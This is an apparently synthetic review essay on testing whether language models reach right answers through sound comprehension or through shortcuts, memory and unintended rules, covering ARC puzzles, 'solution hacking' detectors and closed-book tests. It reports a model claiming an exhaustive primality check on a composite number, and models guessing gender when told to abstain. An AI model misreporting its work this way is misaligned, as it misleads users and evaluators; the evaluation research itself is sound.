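# Whether language models reach correct answers through sound comprehension, and how to test it

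## Correct answers and the routes that lead to them

Researchers usually measure how well language models answer questions about a text by answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer matches a reference answer. Accuracy doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. The model may have worked it out from the text, known the fact beforehand, matched a few words, or guessed. A smaller body of research tests the route, meaning how a model gets from the text and question to its answer, whether or not it writes any of that down.

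*SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a test of separate comprehension skills, illustrates the problem with a five-sentence text about *Hannibal and Scipio*, an English tragedy of the 1630s. The first sentence names the author, Thomas Nabbes. The second is about the first performance, the third is about Nabbes's birth and his father's work as a farmer, and the fourth is about his grandfather. The fifth is about Thomas's time at Exeter College, which he left without a degree, and is the only sentence that contains the words "educated at". The question is where the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* was educated.

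An expert splits the question in two, asking first who wrote the play and then where that person studied. According to sentence one, Nabbes wrote the play, and according to sentence five, he studied at Exeter College. Both are supporting sentences, meaning that a reader needs them to establish the answer. A question that requires joining two or more separate facts is a multi-hop question.

A model can also reach "Exeter College", and get full marks, in two other ways. It may have learned the fact in training. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a garbled memory in which John Smith, who studied at Exeter College, wrote the play, so the model has the wrong author but the right college. Or the model may search the text for words from the question and find the one sentence containing "educated at", without working out who wrote the play. This second way is a shortcut, a cue or strategy that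 often yields the right answer without the understanding the question should test.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound routes

Crossing the answer with the route gives four cases. For the Nabbes question they might look like this:

| | Sound route | Unsound route |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Joins sentences one and five and answers "Exeter College" | Remembers the college, or picks the sentence with "educated at", and answers "Exeter College" |
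| Wrong answer | Joins sentences one and five, then writes down some other college | Takes the first place name near "Thomas Nabbes" and answers "Worcestershire" |

Answer accuracy is the sum of the top row, so a model that scores 80% might have got 78 points by reading and 2 by luck, or 50 by reading and 30 from memory and word-matching.

Counting the cases in the top-right box requires labelling answers and reasoning separately. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* for 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics problems. They found 130 solutions with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and a false step. So roughly one in six right answers came with a mistake that nobody could have spotted from the answer alone. The count of 24 is uncertain, because the label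 marks the earliest false claim whether or not the answer depended on it, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people check 2,598 responses to multi-hop questions from three modestly sized open models. Each response included a trace, the reasoning a model writes before or with its answer. The models got 2,114 answers right, but only 1,914 traces passed every check, so at least 200 right answers came with a faulty trace.

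The bottom-left box should be empty when the text settles the question, because the answer can't be wrong if every step from text to answer holds. The cases that end up there are mostly late slips and bad marking. Chu and colleagues print a trace on which of two films, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, had the earlier-born director. The model looks up both directors, concludes correctly that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, and then answers *Please Give*. Of the 484 wrong answers in their sample, 132 came with traces in which every step had support, although some of those traces pursued a different question from the one asked. As for marking, Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense, so a model with flawless physics would have lost marks on them.

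### Local and global comprehension

Psychologists described how people understand text decades before there were language models to test. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) break the meaning of a text into propositions, each consisting of a predicate and its arguments, the things it relates. In a simplified version of their notation, sentence one of the Nabbes text gives WRITE (NABBES, PLAY) and sentence five gives ATTEND (NABBES, EXETER COLLEGE). The two connect because they share the argument NABBES. Such connections form the microstructure, the local level of the text. The macrostructure is the level above it, roughly the gist. A reader derives the gist by dropping details that nothing later depends on, by generalising over several propositions, or by combining a sequence into one larger event, such as shopping, which normally includes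 paying.

In this model, people read in cycles. Working memory holds only a few propositions, so the reader takes in a small batch, keeps some of it, and tries to connect the next batch to what was kept. If nothing overlaps, the reader has to search back through earlier text or infer a missing link, both of which take effort. Related sentences are therefore harder to connect when they are far apart. Local comprehension is understanding what one sentence, or a few neighbouring ones, says, while global comprehension depends on combining parts spread over a whole text. The Nabbes question needs a little global comprehension, since its supporting sentences are the first and last of five, but a question about the theme of a novel needs far more.

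The sentences of a text can be linked to one another without forming a coherent whole. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) quotes a short text by Samet and Schank in which two Danish fishmongers fight. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison. Anders is twice the cousin's age, once lived in Italy, and has a wife who lost her bathing cap and whose car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before it, but the reader ends up with no picture of any particular situation.

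Psychologists call that missing picture a situation model, meaning the reader's representation of the state of affairs a text describes, over and above its words and propositions. The first evidence Zwaan and Radvansky cite for it is a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later, many of them wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. People who had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made that mistake. The two versions differed by the same pronoun in both cases, but they described different scenes only when the turtles were beside the log.

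A reader can take in every statement in a text without understanding the situation it describes. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate this in *Comprehension* with a passage about heart valves. A reader who never connects the statements to the layout of the heart might recite the passage, and might even say correctly that it is about valves, yet be unable to work out how the heart functions. A test that asks only for what the passage states would not detect this failure.

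The standard way to test whether people keep track of a whole text while they read its parts is to plant a contradiction. Richter and Singer (2017), in *Discourse updating*, review a story by Albrecht and O'Brien in which a character called Mary orders a cheeseburger. Readers take longer over that sentence if the story has earlier described Mary as a vegetarian than if it has described her as a lover of junk food. The sentence is easy to understand on its own, so the delay must come from something the reader has carried over from earlier in the text.

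However, people are worse at this than the reading times suggest. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, asked 180 participants to judge, sentence by sentence, whether short stories stayed consistent. In one story, two men watch a card game in the park, and after about 70 words of unrelated background, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. Participants missed about 43% of such contradictions. Earlier work that Frick and Schüler set out to replicate had found much the same with texts that did slow readers down. So a contradiction can disturb a person's reading without the person being able to report it. A researcher who measured only reading times would therefore draw a different conclusion about human comprehension from one who measured only judgements.

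### What "process" can mean

This difficulty is worse with models. Researchers who say they examine a model's comprehension "process" may be observing the evidence it cites, the trace it writes, how its answers change when the text changes, or its internal computation.

Asking for evidence is the simplest test. The model must name the sentences that support its answer, which in the Nabbes example are the first and the fifth. Xiao and colleagues found that four models from 2024 gave a right answer with the wrong supporting sentences on 2% to 5% of questions that needed one sentence, and on 13% to 23% of questions that needed several. The scoring requires an exact match with the reference set, so a model that cited one sentence too many probably counts as citing the wrong ones. A correct citation shows that the model can find the evidence, but not that it used the evidence to answer, because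 it could answer from memory and look for a matching sentence afterwards.

A trace offers more to check. Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if the evidence or earlier steps support every substantive step, and globally sufficient if it addresses the question asked and establishes the answer given. A trace that meets both conditions contains a valid argument, which may be all a reader willing to check it needs. Chu and colleagues treat faithfulness, or whether that argument produced the answer, as a separate question. For example, a model that remembered Exeter College could still write out the expert's two steps correctly.

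Researchers can also alter the text instead of relying on the model's own account. If they delete the sentence about Exeter College and the model still answers "Exeter College", it must be remembering or guessing. If they delete the first sentence instead, a model that only matches words will give the same answer, while a model that reads carefully will no longer have the link between the play and its author. The second model might still guess the answer, since the text is mostly about Nabbes, so a single deletion rarely settles how a model reached its answer.

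*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies this method to questions about what one character thinks that another character thinks. When the open models Gemma and Qwen3 answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that decides the answer lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats (natural-log units) for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen3. Even the smaller drop made the answer about 180,000 times less likely. Hiding random paragraphs had almost no effect. The paper also examines wrong answers that would have been right for a simpler question with fewer layers of belief. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the paragraph that mattered most was the one supporting the simpler question. These results are good evidence about which passage an answer depends on, but they don't show much about what the model did with it.

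Researchers can also test for memory by changing what the text states instead of hiding it. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names with fictitious ones and found that models did worse but rarely gave the real-world answer when they failed. Familiarity therefore helped them, but they weren't simply copying out remembered facts. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models record attributes of people from texts. In the main test, current models followed the text every time it contradicted what they knew about a public figure. This is reassuring, but for Nabbes memory and text agree, and a conflict test shows only which one a model follows when they differ.

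*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of stories, each with a coherent version and one containing a contradiction. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal states at the end of the critical sentence, and it distinguished the two versions 80% to 96% of the time. Yet when the models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, four of the six gave the two versions average ratings less than a point apart. This closely resembles the human readers who slow down at a contradiction without noticing it. The resemblance may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to tell the probe where the contradiction was, and they concede that it may have picked up surprise rather than incoherence.

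A probe shows that information is present in a model, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the computation and observe the effect on the output. Such experiments have revealed shortcuts that could not be seen from outside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity in a chain of facts directly to the last. In the Nabbes example, they would link the play directly to the college, skipping the author. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that such direct recall plays a larger part in weaker models and on harder questions. These methods require access to a model's internal states, which de Langis and colleagues could not get for proprietary models and so left them out.

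### Why an unsound route matters

A model that reaches a correct answer by an unsound route may fail on the next text. Xiao and colleagues grant that the route would matter little if the model were always right. If the Nabbes text also said where one of the actors was educated, the word-matcher would have two candidates and no way to choose between them. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, Gemma and Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, got 64% and 56% on nested-belief questions that a shortcut could solve, but both got 10% on those that resisted shortcuts. The resistant questions may well be harder in other ways too, but the gap is very large. *Opening the Black Box* reports a similar failure in arithmetic, where models that treated operations as if their order made no difference did well on fixed templates but failed once researchers shuffled the premises.

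Users who cannot check an answer get no warning of any of this. If someone asks what notice period a contract sets, the model might give the usual period from memory, which will be correct for most contracts. It will be wrong if the contract sets an unusual period or none. *When the Text Is Silent* found that when a text lacked the needed evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in what it remembered about a public figure, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. But all three often inferred a person's gender from the name when their instructions were to abstain.

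Better models don't solve the measurement problem and may make it worse. *Hi-Q* (2026), a study of multi-hop question answering over retrieved documents, points out that a stronger model answers a larger share of questions from memory, so its accuracy reveals less about whether the documents helped. Memory is not a bad source in general, since a user who only wants to know where Nabbes studied loses nothing if the model remembers it correctly. The case for caring how a model reaches its answer is strongest in fields such as law and healthcare, where the particular document matters and the reader cannot judge the answer. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that models must read as experts do, which is a stronger and disputed claim.

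## Deciding which routes count as sound

Anyone who wants to test how a model reaches its answers must first decide which routes to accept. One option is to write down how an expert would answer each question and mark the model against that. Another is to accept any route that establishes the answer, even if an expert would find it odd. The same model can do badly by the first standard and well by the second.

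### Requiring an expert's route

Xiao and colleagues choose the expert's route, which they consider the only solution when readers cannot judge an answer for themselves. But those readers need a reliable route, and it helps if somebody else can check it. An expert's route usually meets both conditions, but other routes can too. In the Nabbes example, the expert identifies the playwright first and then his college. A model might instead start with the sentence about Exeter College, work out who "Thomas" is, and then trace him back to the play. It would rely on the same two supporting sentences, and its argument would be just as good.

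The proposal also assumes that experts agree on a route. Kintsch and van Dijk's model of reading suggests that this depends on the question, because a reader's goals determine which propositions matter for the gist. Readers who share a clear goal should therefore form similar gists, while readers with vague goals may differ unpredictably when the text has no conventional form. By that logic, experts should agree closely about where Nabbes studied and much less about the theme of a novel. But this is a theoretical prediction about readers in general, and finding out how often experts take the same route would require observing them at work. Xiao and colleagues did not get their reference routes by watching experts read, so those routes can't show how often experts agree. They took the supporting sentences from annotations in existing datasets, or found them automatically where a dataset had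 none, in one case with help from GPT-4o-mini.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) scores models on engineering problems against an expert's route. Experts wrote 150 templates that generate problems, each with a gold solution and all its intermediate quantities, or milestones. Milestone coverage is the fraction of the gold solution's milestones that the model's solution reaches. A model that reaches four out of five scores 0.8, even if its own method didn't need the fifth.

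This affected a comparison between two of the strongest models. When Gull and colleagues counted only the milestones that a program could match automatically, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference was no longer significant once they excluded the milestones that a judge model considered unnecessary for each model's own route. They conclude that coverage measures how much of the gold route a model shows, not how soundly it reasons. A solution can also reach every milestone and still contain an error.

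### Right reasons and useful results

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asks for less than an expert's route. "You want the right answer for the right reason," she says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, because otherwise you can't trust the system. She grants that how much the reason matters depends on the case. She gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work.

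Sébastien Bubeck, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, is less interested in the question. He wants models to solve important problems and speed up science, and he finds it "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to qualify each success by explaining how the models achieved it.

Mitchell and Bubeck have little to disagree about when people can check the result. Quanta Magazine mentions the unit distance problem, a famous open mathematics problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it. But a one-line answer about the notice period in a contract comes with no evidence, and a user who had to check it against the contract would save little work by asking the model. Bubeck's standard therefore suits proofs and working code much better than most questions about texts.

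Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, described a more practical standard to Quanta. He wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Testers can measure this by changing the problem and seeing whether the method still works.

### Intended and unintended rules in grid puzzles

Mitchell's group has studied the problem with visual puzzles instead of texts. Puzzles are useful here because the solver can state its route as a rule, which researchers can check against examples. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a transformation in a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection with 480 test grids, covering 16 concepts such as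 "inside and outside" and "above and below".

Beger, Yi and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (October 2025). Each model had to return the output grid and state the rule in words. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as arrays of numbers, with one number for each colour. The human answers came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the grids as pictures, drew their output grids in an editor and wrote down their rules.

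The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. In one puzzle, each demonstration removes the top and bottom objects from a stack. A human participant and Claude both stated this rule, which the team classed as intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so the team classed the rule as correct but unintended. Gemini's output grid was also wrong. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which the team classed as incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

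The table gives the results for models with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last four columns sort the correct grids by the rule that came with each one.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
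| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

So about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is a little too low because the team could not classify nearly a fifth of the human rules, and excluding those raises it to about 9%. People also saw only pictures, so they could not exploit the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

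An unintended rule may still be sound, because a few demonstrations are compatible with many rules. Beger and colleagues explicitly decline to call the unintended ones wrong, but such rules seem less dependable in their data. When their figures for correct and incorrect grids are combined, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations. For Gemini the figures are 95% and 54%, and for Claude 77% and 36%. Some of this gap may come from hard puzzles that produce both unintended rules and wrong grids. Some of it comes from the marking, which counts a grid as wrong whenever it differs from the designer's, even if the demonstrations allow it.

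A later experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence. The team gave GPT-5.2 the same ARC puzzles in two forms, one with the usual ten colour numbers and one with arbitrary symbols such as "!" and "?" in their place. The model solved 77% and 81% in two runs with numbers, and 63% and 67% in two runs with symbols. A solver that reasoned about shapes and positions should have done equally well on both. Unfamiliar symbols might be harder for a model to process for other reasons, but a drop of about 14 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a general grasp of the rules.

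Answer accuracy can also understate how sound a model's route is. When the puzzles came as images, o3 got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of them. Gemini got about 6% right and stated the intended rule for almost 24%. The models often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact rates. First, classifying a rule takes judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. Second, the models were inconsistent. The team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and the rule fell into the same class in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, so they do describe a model's tendencies, but a model doesn't seem to solve a given puzzle by one fixed route.

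### Newer models and harder tests of the same rule

Follow-up studies have tested newer models with different measures, so they don't show whether the share of unintended rules has fallen since o3. The largest, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026), generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle, and gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. It measured whether a model could apply a puzzle's rule repeatedly and didn't ask the model to state the rule.

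The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time, so it must often have had something like the right rule. But if success depended only on whether it had the rule, the 93% and 23% would be much closer together. The model attempted each grid separately, so it may have inferred different rules for different grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one.

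Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model on the puzzles from scratch. It completely solved 2% of them with three examples of each puzzle, and 58% with 24 examples. This fits the idea that too many partial rules and shortcuts are consistent with only a few examples. The internal states of Qwen3.5-27B grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, more strongly than by the designers' concepts. This suggests that what counts as "intended" may partly reflect how the designers chose to group the puzzles. Both groupings are abstractions, but the study did not establish that the model uses either to solve the puzzles.

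Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had models write the rule as a program and ran the program on about 300 further examples, which tested the rule without anyone having to read a description of it. An unusual program passes as long as its outputs are right, so the test comes close to accepting any valid route. In separate conversations, the models also had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair that did, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

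GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary ARC puzzles, but these three and two open-weight models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative than the size of the gap. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the mistaken answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so most of the mistakes probably did not come from consistently following a different but reasonable rule. Gemini and Claude were about equal on ordinary accuracy, but Gemini was ahead by almost 21 points on passing all five tests.

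People are an imperfect standard for these puzzles as well. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to ARC puzzles. The researchers had a language model edit the program for the correct rule and kept any version that reproduced a person's wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors. The resulting programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, and about a fifth of the errors they explained came from rules that fit only some of the examples. On one set of puzzles, 41% of these partial rules fit one or more of the first examples on the screen and failed on later ones. The researchers found similar oversimplification in models.

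In 1.7% of the explained errors, the person's rule fit every example but gave a different answer from the designer's. These people got no credit, although nothing in the puzzle ruled out their rules. Such cases are rare, but a tester has to decide how to treat a valid route to an unintended answer.

### Solution hacking

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, August 2026) proposes a standard that is looser than requiring the expert's route but stricter than accepting any valid route. It defines solution hacking as reaching a correct answer by a shortcut instead of the skill the problem is meant to test. The team compares each solution with the strategies that experts would accept for the problem, which may include several besides the reference solution.

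A solution must meet three criteria to count as a hack. First, the shortcut replaces an essential step, so guessing an incidental value doesn't count. Second, it bypasses the skill in question instead of exercising it in an unexpected way. Third, the reasoning doesn't independently establish the answer, and shows at most that the answer fits some of the conditions.

The criteria concern the role of a step, so the same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two chemistry solutions that test candidate compounds. In one, the model must identify a metal salt. It first derives an equation from the data, then tries iron, checks every condition and uses the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the other, the model must identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It proposes thallium sulphate from memory, confirms that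 the percentage matches, and stops. Thallium carbonate would be 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%, but the model never calculates these percentages, so it gives no reason to prefer sulphate.

Their main mathematical example is much less convincing. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplies runs of six primes until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues say that this meets all three criteria, since the model replaced the intended derivation with a numerical search and verified only that its candidates match the product.

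But matching the product is enough, because every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. If six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes can. Searching around the sixth root of the product is also sensible, because that root must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes. The third criterion is therefore not met, and the solution isn't a hack by Ren and colleagues' own definition. It also resembles the candidate testing they accept elsewhere, where the method is standard and the check is conclusive.

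The sixth root and unique factorisation are both number theory, and their description of the case doesn't give the intended derivation. This weakens their possible reply that the model avoided the number theory the problem exists to test. A better objection is that the model may not have done the calculations it reports. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867. An early version of the team's automatic detector accepted the claim, and a human expert caught the error by doing the arithmetic. A solution by search deserves credit only if somebody confirms that the search took place or checks the result.

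The example is awkward because the definition combines two concerns. A person who wants to know the six primes cares only about whether the solution proves the answer. A benchmark designer also cares about whether the model used the skill under test, because the score is supposed to predict how it will do on other problems. The thallium solution neither proves its answer nor uses that skill. The prime solution does prove its answer, so it can fail only if the designer had a particular method in mind and can justify insisting on it. For questions about a text, whether the solution proves the answer usually matters more. A model that finds Exeter College by matching words has not ruled out the alternatives, and neither has the thallium solution.

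### Counting hacks

To find out how common hacking is, Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts considered 35% of them hacks, but this doesn't estimate the normal rate, because the team had deliberately included many solutions that looked suspicious. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label alone, so the labels can't show how often two experts would agree. This is a serious gap because the definition depends on what experts accept.

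The team used the labels to build a detector that has three language models vote on whether a solution is a hack. A model never votes on its own solutions, and in those cases the other two must agree. The detector matched the experts' labels 75% of the time. It found 63 of the 103 hacks (61% recall) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions, so about a third of its flags were wrong by the experts' labels.

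With the error rates above, the detector would overestimate the rate of hacks whenever fewer than about 30% of the solutions were hacks. If 10 of 100 solutions were hacks, for example, it would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90, for a total of 21. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the detector misses more hacks than it wrongly reports, but this doesn't guarantee undercounting for every model and type of problem. Undercounting is still plausible, because the false alarm rate is probably lower outside a sample full of suspicious solutions, and because the estimates for three models went up when a separate analysis corrected an earlier detector's flag rates for its errors.

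The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct answer. Only the two harder groups include solutions from old and weak models such as GPT-4.1. Counting just the strongest current model from each family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, which is a smaller but still large increase.

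Difficulty explains only part of the variation in rates. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest sets in the study but had the lowest rate, 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. This seems likely, though they did not test it directly.

For ranking models, the more useful figure is the share of correct answers that the detector flags. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only for correct answers without a hack:

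adjusted accuracy = answer accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged as hacks)

Excluding flagged answers changes the order of the top two models. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of problems correctly, but the detector flagged 21.0% of those correct answers as hacks, which leaves an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%. Kimi-K3 answered 46.9% correctly, with 11.0% of those flagged, which leaves 41.7%. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 1.2 points on answer accuracy but trails by 3.7 points on adjusted accuracy.

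The reversal would hold despite a fair amount of error if the detector is about as error-prone on both models. If a third of the flags were wrong for each model, Kimi-K3 would still be about 20 answers ahead. But the error rates may differ. Ren and colleagues found that their earlier detector's verdicts tended to depend on whether a text looked like a derivation, while experts checked whether the model had done the work. A model that writes up its guesses more fully could therefore gain an advantage. Kimi-K3 also gave no response on 7.2% of the problems. If the accuracy figures leave those problems out, counting them as failures would reduce its adjusted accuracy to about 38.7% and almost close the gap. The comparison shows that the way a tester treats routes can decide which model looks better, but it is weak evidence that Kimi-K3 reasons better than GPT-5.5.

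Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding shortcuts, to see whether the models could have derived their answers properly. In the strictest version, a model had to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. Across the three models from the expert study, the share of solutions flagged as hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Answer accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost answers were ones the detector had already discounted, and the models mostly replaced them with refusals instead of derivations. On contest mathematics, a milder instruction to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes produce sound solutions there when told to. In physics, where few correct answers had been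 hacks, the strictest instruction lowered adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%, because the models declined problems they could have solved properly.

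## Removing questions that can be answered without reading

A question can't test reading if a model can answer it without the text. The simplest check is a closed-book test, in which researchers ask the question without giving the model the text.

Researchers also use two variants. In a text-only test, the system gets the text but not the question, and can do well if most questions in the dataset ask for the same kind of thing. In an options-only test, it gets only the choices of a multiple-choice question, and can do well if the right choice tends to stand out from the others.

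### Students without the passages

Psychologists first ran this kind of test on people. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. The researchers concluded that the SAT reading task substantially measured things other than reading comprehension.

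Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, disagreed. Their *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996) examined the clues that students get from neighbouring questions. The SAT asks several questions about each passage, and together they can reveal a good deal about its subject. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply to an earlier critique by Freedle and Kostin, Katz's group stressed the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. But this correlation is weak evidence, because well-read students probably guess better and also understand passages better. The two scores would therefore be correlated even if every student who had a passage relied on it.

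Revising the SAT in the 1990s did not remove the problem. Powers and Wilson (1993) studied the new questions in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. Education Week (1994) reported that their 350 high school juniors, who answered without the passages, scored above chance but lower than 10,000 students who had read them, with gaps of up to 21 percentage points on some questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the revised exam, also found scores far above chance and classified more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

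### The same test on machines

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the method to five datasets that researchers used to compare reading systems. They removed the question by pairing each passage with a random question, and removed the passage by replacing it with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. They then trained standard systems of the time on the altered data. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

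| Dataset and task | Full data | Question only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What, missing names in news | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN, missing names in news summaries | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD, questions on Wikipedia passages (word overlap) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

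The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and asks for the word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, a system did slightly better without the story than with it. On one task in bAbI, a set of artificial stories built from templates, a system without the story got 91%, compared with 93% for a system that had it.

CNN and SQuAD held up well. The CNN dataset replaces all names with anonymous markers, so a system could not use what it had learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed. But the systems of 2018 learned most of what they knew from the dataset itself. A language model is trained on much of the web and may be able to answer a question about where a Norman general served without seeing the passage, so a dataset that passed in 2018 may fail today.

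Current closed-book scores can be high. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (September 2026), a language model answered 44.1% of questions about literary works correctly from memory, and 91.5% when it had the relevant chapters. The closed-book figure may be too high, because the judge model returned no verdict on 45 of the 104 answers. The score probably excludes them, since 26 correct answers out of the remaining 59 is 44.1%. If all 45 were wrong, the score would be 25%.

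Models can answer many questions from memory even in specialist subjects. *OenoBench* (August 2026), a test of wine knowledge, flags 1,601 questions as answerable without a source and ties another 1,665 to a source. Every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, scored 27 to 40 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others. Some of this gap is expected, since the flag marks questions that are answerable from memory. Differences in difficulty don't fully explain the rest, because the gap still averaged 26 points among the hardest questions.

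### How much of a score comes from the text

Testers can work out how much the text contributes by comparing accuracy with the text, accuracy without it, and the accuracy of random guessing. For missing names in the Children's Book Test, random guessing would get 10%, because each question has ten candidates. The question-only system got 50.6%, so memory and cues in the question and candidates added 40.6 points. The system with the story got 74.9%, so the story added 24.3 points, or 32% of the full score.

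Two other studies allow the same calculation for language models. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) tested small open models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and scored their answers by word overlap with the reference answer. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about whole novels and removed those that models could answer from memory.

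| Test | With text | Without text | Random guessing | Added by text | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names (Kaushik and Lipton) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 10 | 24.3 | 32% |
| Literary questions (*NS-ST-GraphRAG*) | 91.5 | 44.1 | near 0 | 47.4 | 52% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B (Xia) | 73.3 | 24.1 | low | 49.2 | 67% |
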